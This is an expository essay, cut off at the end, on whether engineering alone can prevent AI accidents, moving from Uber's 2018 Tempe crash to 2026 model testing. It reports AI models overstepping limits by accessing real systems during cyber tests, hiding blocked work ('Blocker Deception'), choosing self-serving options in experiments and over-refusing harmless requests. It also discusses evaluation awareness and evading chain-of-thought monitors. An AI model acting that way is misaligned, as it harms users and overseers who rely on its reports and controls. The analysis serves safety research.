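# Can technical fixes prevent AI accidents without liability, regulation and coordination?

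## AI accidents and the claim that engineering alone cannot prevent them

An AI accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way its developers and users did not intend. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. The usual response is engineering. Researchers look for ways to make AI systems more reliable and easier to inspect, and developers test them before release. Some people who work on AI policy doubt that this is enough. Careful design and testing take time and money, so a company that skips them may get to market before its competitors. On this view, courts, regulators or agreements among competitors must first give developers a stronger incentive to be careful. Others expect engineers to prevent most accidents, helped by customers who will not pay for products that fail.

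### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds a third category, structural risk, to the common division of AI risk into accidents and misuse.

Accident risk is the risk of the unintended harm just described. People who work on it mostly try to make systems interpretable, so that humans have some insight into how they behave, and robust, so that an error or an unfamiliar situation does not lead to catastrophic failure. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance by faking a politician's voice or automating fraud. The usual remedies are to limit who can obtain dangerous technology, review research before publication, and punish offenders.

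Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI, and it needs neither a malfunction nor a villain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped bring on the First World War. The trains ran exactly as their designers intended. The remedy for a structural risk is to change the incentives, through regulation, liability or agreement. (Whether the three categories still match three kinds of remedy is a dispute of its own.)

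AI can change the environment in which people compete. For example, better submarine tracking could make a nuclear power fear for its deterrent. That environment can also change how people build AI, so what looks like a simple accident may be partly caused by corporate decisions or market pressures.

### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticize the accident view for considering only the last step in a causal chain, the system that misbehaved. This view implies that the engineer should have been more patient, competent or cautious. On the structural view, a different engineer would often have left the risk about where it was, because they would have faced the same deadlines and rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such accidents to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

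They conclude from this that technical investments are "not sufficient by themselves" and that someone must also change the pressures. Legislatures, agencies and courts can do that within a country, though regulators often lack the money and skill. No authority exists to do it between countries.

How much technical fixes can do depends largely on whether another engineer in the same position would have made the same choices. Better training and better tools are a remedy in their own right if engineers have real latitude, but they help much less if competition determines engineers' choices in advance, as formal models of technology races suggest it can. Zwetsloot and Dafoe rely mainly on illustration to argue that competition constrains these choices, and they work through only one actual AI accident.

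### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, was testing the car with one employee behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, commentators first blamed brittle vision software, but investigators then found that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close the unit.

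The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its work nine months after they wrote. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records what the software did second by second.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object; the software classifies it as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
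| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies the object as a bicycle, first static, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle again, now fully in the car's path; the software registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
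| 0.2 | The suppression ends; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right about the timing in a physical sense, since the car needed only about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop from 44 mph. But the software did not register a hazard until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for jaywalking, even though Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The commentators who blamed perception had identified much of the cause.

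### Why the brakes did not act

Two separate braking systems could have helped, and "switched off" describes them unequally well.

Uber's software could brake fairly hard, at up to 7 metres per second squared. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It then used its full permitted braking only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber told the NTSB that it had built in the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no need. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, which was public when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, had described this more simply, saying that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

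Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake, a separate system, was off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

The reasons on record are technical. The evidence for pressure comes mostly from Business Insider, whose reporters spoke in 2018 with seven current and former Uber employees and read internal emails. The reporters described leaders who feared that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and who planned to win him over with a demonstration ride around April. In November 2017 a product manager circulated a document that allowed one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced by email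 that they were disabling hard braking and sharp swerves for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could endanger inattentive drivers nearby. One employee pointed out that a gentler car would also give a smoother ride. Fortune (2018) reported, citing the New York Times, that Uber had planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe state a motive as fact, but the engineers' own email does not support it, and none of the NTSB's nineteen findings concerns competition or the chief executive's ride. The timing does suggest that motive, and the anonymous insiders may well be right about their managers.

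The paper leaves out a detail of the same crash that better supports its argument. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave up a layer of protection for speed by cutting the crew to one. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test vehicles, and employees told Business Insider that it let the unit log more miles without hiring more drivers. Self-driving companies at the time treated miles driven without human help as a measure of progress. Uber later conceded that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives".

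That decision mattered a great deal on the night. The lone operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

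According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving unit had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division and no safety manager. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. When investigators asked Arizona officials what safety information they had sought from self-driving companies, the officials said they had collected none, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the crash an accident because he considered it "predictable and avoidable". It is still an accident as the term is used here, because nobody intended the harm.

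### What a technical fix would have changed

If Uber had removed the one-second delay and let the software brake for unavoidable collisions too, but had kept its other limits, the change would have done little to help Herzberg. One of those limits allowed braking to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. The car was travelling at 43 mph with 1.2 seconds left, so by a rough calculation it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39.

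Other fixes would have done far more. Volvo simulated its own emergency brake in 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The car missed her in 17, because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also tested the same model of car on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either stopped short of the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalkers. That version classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her and braked in time.

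These fixes did not require a scientific advance. By December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority, and Volvo's braking system stayed enabled from then on. The work took at most nine months, which leaves the question of why Uber had not done it by March.

In between, a woman had died, Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's testing in the state, the company had commissioned an outside review, and Pennsylvania, where it wanted to resume testing, had published guidance for test permits. Nobody can tell from one case which of these prompted the company to act, or whether shame alone would have been enough.

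### Technical, institutional and competitive remedies

Moving the radars to another frequency is a technical remedy, meaning research, engineering or testing that makes a system less likely to fail or makes its failures easier to find.

An institutional remedy is a law, court, regulator, auditor or insurer that changes what a developer must do or pay. For example, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and that experts review the plan before the state allowed testing. The board acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether such state rules work.

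A competitive remedy changes how rivals compete. After the crash, Uber took its cars off the road while Waymo and GM kept theirs on it, so Uber lost ground by being cautious. If all three had agreed beforehand to keep two people in every test car, none would have fallen behind by doing so. As precedents, Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, under which countries jointly gave up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A law that binds every rival equally is both an institutional and a competitive remedy.

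Much of what went wrong in Tempe was a failure of ordinary management, which is separate from engineering, law and coordination between companies. A commentary on the crash, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, treats this as the primary fault, because every prototype makes dangerous mistakes and the safety of a test programme therefore depends on its arrangements for the human driver. A company can fix those arrangements by itself. Liability, regulation and coordination matter to the extent that it would not do so without them.

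### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The automatic braking system already installed in the self-driving Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe would probably have saved her life if it had been switched on, regardless of Arizona law. This is strong evidence against the claim that technical fixes cannot prevent AI accidents without liability, regulation and coordination, if the claim means that the fixes do nothing on their own.

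They may mean that technical remedies protect people less than they could because developers under pressure leave them unused. The Tempe crash fits this reading well, since a working brake had been disabled and hardly anyone watched the video from the cameras. But a single crash cannot show how much competition reduces protection in general. Measuring that would require comparing developers under heavier and lighter pressure, or the same developer before and after the pressure changed.

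Or they may mean that technical remedies do not suffice, which is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote. This is the hardest of the three claims to test, partly because it depends on how much risk one accepts. In hindsight, some fix would nearly always have prevented a given crash, so the claim has to be about an industry over time: as long as leaving out a fix is profitable, some developer will leave it out, and neither customers nor reputation will correct this soon enough. The Tempe crash offers mixed support. Uber dropped the second operator to test faster, but its engineers had technical grounds for disabling the brakes and might have done the same without competitors. A competitive industry that reached very low accident rates without outside rules would be strong evidence against the claim, but proof that a particular fix works would not.

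## How reliability research and testing reduce accidents

After the Tempe crash, Uber ran its newer software through a simulation of the same crash, and the simulated car braked in time. Companies that build general-purpose AI models use a similar process of finding out why a system failed, changing it, and checking whether it fails again. Their job is harder in one respect, because nobody writes the behaviour of a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), whereas Uber's engineers wrote the one-second braking delay themselves and could look it up. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text and then on practice tasks, and they learn what it does mainly by trying it out.

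Mistakes also do more harm than they did a few years ago, because developers now sell these models as agents. An agent works through a task by itself, writing code, opening files and visiting websites. An agent that goes wrong can delete data or break into a computer, whereas a chatbot could only give a bad answer.

### From failure to release decision

People can stop a failure at roughly six points before it reaches the public. Researchers explain why it happens, and training makes it rarer. Testers find the failures that remain, engineers fix them, testers retest the model, and someone decides whether to release it.

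One failure went through most of these steps in 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, built a new test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the limits of its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without the public product's safeguards. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

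OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes safety work at several stages of development. OpenAI changed the mix of text the model learned from and the way it graded the model's practice tasks. It retried jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that had worked on its models in earlier testing. It also introduced a "blocking" evaluation of the model's alignment, meaning how far the model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's own staff could not use the model until this evaluation was done.

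A fall from 48% to zero is a large improvement on this particular failure. It is weaker evidence of improvement on similar failures, because a developer who builds a test around a known incident also knows what to train against. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash had the same weakness.

Explaining a failure, training against it and designing a good test are technical work, and more skilled people or better ideas will improve them. Fixing and retesting also take skill, but mostly they take time, because a fix can break something else and every changed model needs testing again. The release decision requires authority, because even an excellent testing team can't prevent accidents if nobody can delay a launch on its advice. This is why the word "blocking" matters in OpenAI's description. People inside some AI companies have described hurried testing, which undermines fixing, retesting and the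 release decision.

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had more serious problems that summer, which show that a failure can still happen after testers have found it. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

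*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both model flaws in earlier system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model, so it knew about them and whatever it did in response was not enough. However, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so an ordinary customer would have faced a lower risk.

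### What a clean result proves

Testers often report running a model many times without seeing a failure. The more runs they did, the more reassuring that result is.

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When testers have seen no failures, the conventional 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

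| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day this leaves room for, at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is a worst case, and a model with 3,000 clean runs may never fail. But the tests alone cannot distinguish that model from one that fails a thousand times a day. Those failures would be a nuisance if they were clumsy sentences but a disaster if they were deleted databases.

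A developer that cuts its tests from 3,000 to 300 raises both figures tenfold and is more likely to get a clean report. A model that fails once in a thousand tasks has about a 74% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure, but only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000. Readers who see only "no failures found" will therefore think better of the developer that tested less.

Testing can usually reveal common failures in a small number of runs. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of AISI's runs, and at that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of exposing the problem. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on OpenAI's test of overreach. Even a hundred cases without a failure would make a true rate above about 3% unlikely, far below 48%.

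Researchers often leave this kind of arithmetic out. In a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on how people measure the abilities and safety of language models, cites this review. The 16% figure covers benchmarks in general, so it does not show how carefully developers analyse their private safety tests.

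### How the arithmetic breaks down

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent, resemble real use, and involve the same model the public will get. The model must also behave the same way in tests as it would elsewhere, and testers must notice every failure. Problems emerged with each of these assumptions in 2026.

AI incidents can be hard to notice, even in a company's own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for outside reviewers. It then widened the search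 to some 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

So the failure had occurred during a test and the company had a record of it, but no one noticed it for about seven months. If testers notice only half of all failures, 3,000 runs with no reported failure are no better evidence of reliability than 1,500 such runs in which testers would have noticed every failure.

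Dividing the four incidents by 481 million transcripts gives a tiny failure rate that means very little. The first pass found signs of internet access in only about 2% of the transcripts, and a model cannot break into an outside computer that it cannot reach. The incidents were also not independent. All four happened in test environments from the same outside partner, where Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it anyway. More runs in properly sealed environments would have revealed nothing about this danger.

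OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, it simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests based on real tasks provide better evidence than invented puzzles, although OpenAI's staff may use a coding agent differently from the public.

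The comparison may overstate the improvement. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there, so a monitor that relied on those notes would raise fewer flags even if the behaviour had not changed. But Forkast, a news site, reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, monitors that check only the model's actions work better on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor. The improvement is most likely real, though it could be smaller than half.

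Test results also go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had a system card by 17 November, eleven weeks later. Even within one release, customers may not receive the model that testers examined. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, so it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. The fix was sensible, but strictly speaking it produced a different model, and earlier results apply to that model only if the change had no side effects. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend "version-locked" evaluation, which ties each result to the exact version that produced it.

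### Models that recognise tests

A language model might behave more carefully when it detects that it is being tested, unlike a car's vision software, which does not detect that a pedestrian is a dummy and adjust for it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they look for it by checking whether a model's written reasoning mentions that the situation seems to be a test.

According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length. OpenAI calls a related behaviour, in which a model reasons about how someone will judge it, "metagaming". Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats metagaming as something to look for during training as well as in evaluations.

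A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, only the other tests provide evidence about its failure rate. If it recognises a fraction *r* of tests, *n* clean runs count as only *n*(1 − *r*). With *r* at 41%, 3,000 clean runs count as about 1,770, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. A developer could make up for that by running more tests. With *r* at 99%, the same 3,000 runs count as 30, and the bound is about 10%. With *r* at 100%, running more tests would not lower the bound.

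The measured figure probably understates how often the model recognises tests, since a model can recognise a test without writing so. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the model recognises all tests equally often. The most important tests tempt a model to do something dramatic, and these may be the easiest to recognise.

### What improved in GPT-6.2, and what got worse

The recent GPT-6.2 models show both gains and losses in reliability. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. GPT-6 Astra had already been much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls in realistic office settings.

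In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce it.

An unreported obstacle matters, even if it seems minor compared with an unauthorised transaction, because someone who hands a day's work to an agent relies on its report to know which parts to check. If the agent does not report a failure, the user may build on the mistake instead of repairing it. The fix also covers only one product, because instructions in that product do not change the model that other businesses build into their own.

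Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, highlights two more of OpenAI's findings. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. He adds that GPT-6 Astra already sometimes recognised tests without saying so. He argues that as models improve, tests become more misleading and the challenge grows, so a developer whose alignment scores only hold steady is falling behind.

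That claim goes further than the scores justify. The model could be as well aligned as the last one, or it could be worse aligned and better at passing tests. But Mowshowitz is right that the second possibility becomes more likely when test recognition rises and scores do not. He is also right to compare alignment with ability, because a more capable model needs a lower failure rate to be equally safe. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had released publicly to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI.

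Ulurmak and Kurban argue on similar grounds that developers should report a model's capability, the robustness of its behaviour and the openness of its developer separately, not as one safety score. A combined score could rise just because the model became more capable. They also found no single set of safety tests that all the leading developers apply in the same way, which makes it hard to say whether one company's models are safer than another's.

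### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers cannot directly test how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe, so they argue from indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, in a form close to a safety case, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It bases the second claim on its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

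METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

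Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not test the models or inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Because Anthropic had that right, the review's criticism deserves less suspicion than praise would.

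METR (2026) had already raised this complaint in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage the company's work. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model, and thought evaluation awareness might make detection less likely. Anthropic concedes part of the point in the August report, which lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

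Safety that depends on a model's limited abilities lasts only while those limits do. In November, METR published a second review of the August report, this time with access to extensive private data, on the danger that AI systems will take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for such research. The main reason for believing the models safe was therefore weakening, while METR still judged the methods that should replace it inadequate.

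### Limits that would remain without competitors

If only one company built advanced AI, with no rivals and no launch deadline, several of the problems above would shrink. The company could run 30,000 tests instead of the current 3,000, repeat them after every fix, search its records before an outsider prompted it to, and give reviewers all the data they asked for. These steps depend on money, time and will. So does avoiding misconfigured test environments like Anthropic's, since checking whether a simulation is connected to the internet requires no scientific discovery.

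Other problems would be just as hard for the lone developer. It could not draw a representative sample of tasks that nobody has thought of yet. It also could not rule out extremely rare failures by testing, because showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many runs without a failure. To rule out a disaster that must not happen even once, the developer would have to understand why the model will not cause it. More runs would not help at all if the model could recognise every test.

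Above all, the company would not know what to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she considers it hard to tell whether training has improved the models or just taught them to game the benchmarks. Changes in the market would not directly fill this gap in the science.

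Checking a model's reasoning depends partly on research and partly on how the model is designed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, though it saw no sign of the model hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. It concluded that developers need to find ways of auditing alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought. But developers also have some control over how much of its reasoning a model writes down. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, has warned, according to Forkast, that scaling up "opaque recurrence", in which a model does more of its thinking in internal numbers that people cannot read, could destroy monitoring based on the chain of thought. A developer without rivals could turn down such a design even if it made the model cleverer.

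A company that cannot tell whether its model is safe can delay the release until it can. Scientific limits restrict what anyone can know about a model at a given time, but they do not force anyone to release it then. Even companies with rivals sometimes slow down. After the incidents of 2026, as Cotra notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

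## What safety work costs a developer

Making an AI system behave as intended can add expense, delay its release or reduce its performance. Running ten times as many tests, for example, takes both money and time. Researchers call this sacrifice the alignment tax, or safety tax. The tax is presumably neither zero, which would leave developers no reason to release an unsafe model, nor so high that a safe model would be useless and developers could choose only between an unsafe model and none at all.

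### Lost performance, expense and delay

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

A performance tax is a loss of ability. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing that the aligned model needs to do as well as the unaligned one. If it has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's own figure for this case is 40%, because he counts all four attempts instead of the three extra ones.)

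A development tax is what a developer spends on researchers, computing and people to rate the model's answers when it does safety work. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that expense does not depend on the model's size, so it is a smaller share of the total cost for a developer whose models are very expensive.

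Third, safety work delays deployment. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an acceptably aligned product. By the time Leike wrote, the company could reuse much of its data and code, and a similar job took about three months. He did not expect the shorter time to last, because more capable models would eventually need new alignment techniques.

Training a model to behave better can incur all three taxes. Testing it costs money and time but leaves its abilities as they were.

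Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since a business that buys access to a language model can easily switch to another. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and attracted fewer users, though he acknowledges that the three products differed in other ways. Competition is only part of the reason developers would resist the tax. Leike points out that a company without competitors would still dislike it, because weaker models are worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales.

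The added cost of safety matters much less for AI systems that do alignment research, because they do not have to win customers. If such research would otherwise cost 1% of a new model's development budget, safety measures that added 1,000% to that cost would raise it to only 11% of the budget.

### Lowering the tax or getting developers to pay it

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. People can reduce it, either by making today's methods easier to align or by speeding up work on methods that are already easier to align. They can also make sure companies and governments are willing to accept it.

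Technical work can reduce the tax, but getting developers to accept it usually takes institutional or competitive measures, such as liability for harm or an agreement among rivals. A company's leaders may also accept the tax because they care about the result, though accepting it is easier when the tax is low.

Whether technical fixes can prevent accidents by themselves thus depends partly on how much tax remains after researchers have done their best to lower it. If almost nothing remains, developers have little reason to leave the fixes out. (How rivals react once safety is cheaper is a separate problem.)

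### What safety training does to reasoning scores

The clearest evidence of a large performance tax comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It mainly tested s1.1-32B, an ordinary language model that other researchers had given extra training in reasoning.

Huang and colleagues trained the model further on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful questions, trying two different sets. In DirectRefusal, which they wrote themselves, the model thinks briefly, in fixed wording, and then refuses. In SafeChain, it reasons at length before answering. They then measured the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

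| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. This loss was a far bigger drawback than the time and computing power required, since the training took only ten minutes on eight chips.

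Two other reasoning models gave mixed results. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by about one percentage point. That is two questions out of 198, which could easily be chance. But the model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points on the same test and became no safer, so a developer can lose substantial capability without gaining any safety.

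These experiments probably overstate how much performance a frontier developer's model loses to safety training. Huang and colleagues used a deliberately simple procedure, with all the safety training at the end and no reasoning practice mixed in. They also measured whether a model refuses harmful questions, which is mostly relevant to misuse. Training an agent to stay within its instructions could reduce performance by more or less than they found.

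### Methods that shrink the loss

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the damage came from the style of the safety examples. Another model or a person had usually written them, so training on them pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. They had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training, and discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task instead of doing it.

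They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the same model, which had an average reasoning score of 57.8% before safety training. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut that score to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples cut it to 48.7%, avoiding about three-quarters of the loss. With the rewritten examples, the average safety score was 96.3%, slightly below the 99.5% from ordinary training and far above the original 38.3%. The method helped much less with another set of examples, STAR-1, where the reasoning score was 44.1% after training on the rewritten examples, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training.

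Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure itself. Training consists of many small adjustments to a model's internal numbers. Let *s* be the adjustment that would most improve safety and *r* the one that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, so that *s* · *r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s* · *r* / |*r*|²) *r*

This removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. The rest is at right angles to *r*, so a sufficiently small step in that direction does not harm reasoning. Real training steps have a finite size, so they can still do some damage, but Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much can build up.

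In a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average on general tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. The score on one of the two coding tests fell more, from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without the correction, the model lost only another point or two on the general tests that Sun and colleagues rechecked, so the correction was not the main reason the loss was small.

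Part of the tax also shifted to refusals of harmless requests. The original model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A safety-trained version refused 47.7%. It is probably the version with the results above, because the safety scores match. Extra training on harmless requests reduced the refusal rate to 22.3%, still almost five times the original. Ordinary customers would see fewer refusals, because the testers chose requests that look suspicious. But a developer that tested only mathematics and coding would have missed most of what its customers lost.

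One experiment comes closer to accident risk. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with invented documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure making up about 1% of the training text. They then described situations to the models and offered two actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions that the invented documents did not cover. Average scores on seven standard tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training achieved most of the benefit, so a developer need not start again. However, answering a two-option question correctly is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and the models were far smaller than those of frontier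 developers.

These results are evidence against the idea that a large performance loss is unavoidable. Within about a year and a half of the first measurements, and without needing any change in the law or the market, researchers had found several ways to avoid most, but not all, of the loss in small models.

### When safety training improves the product

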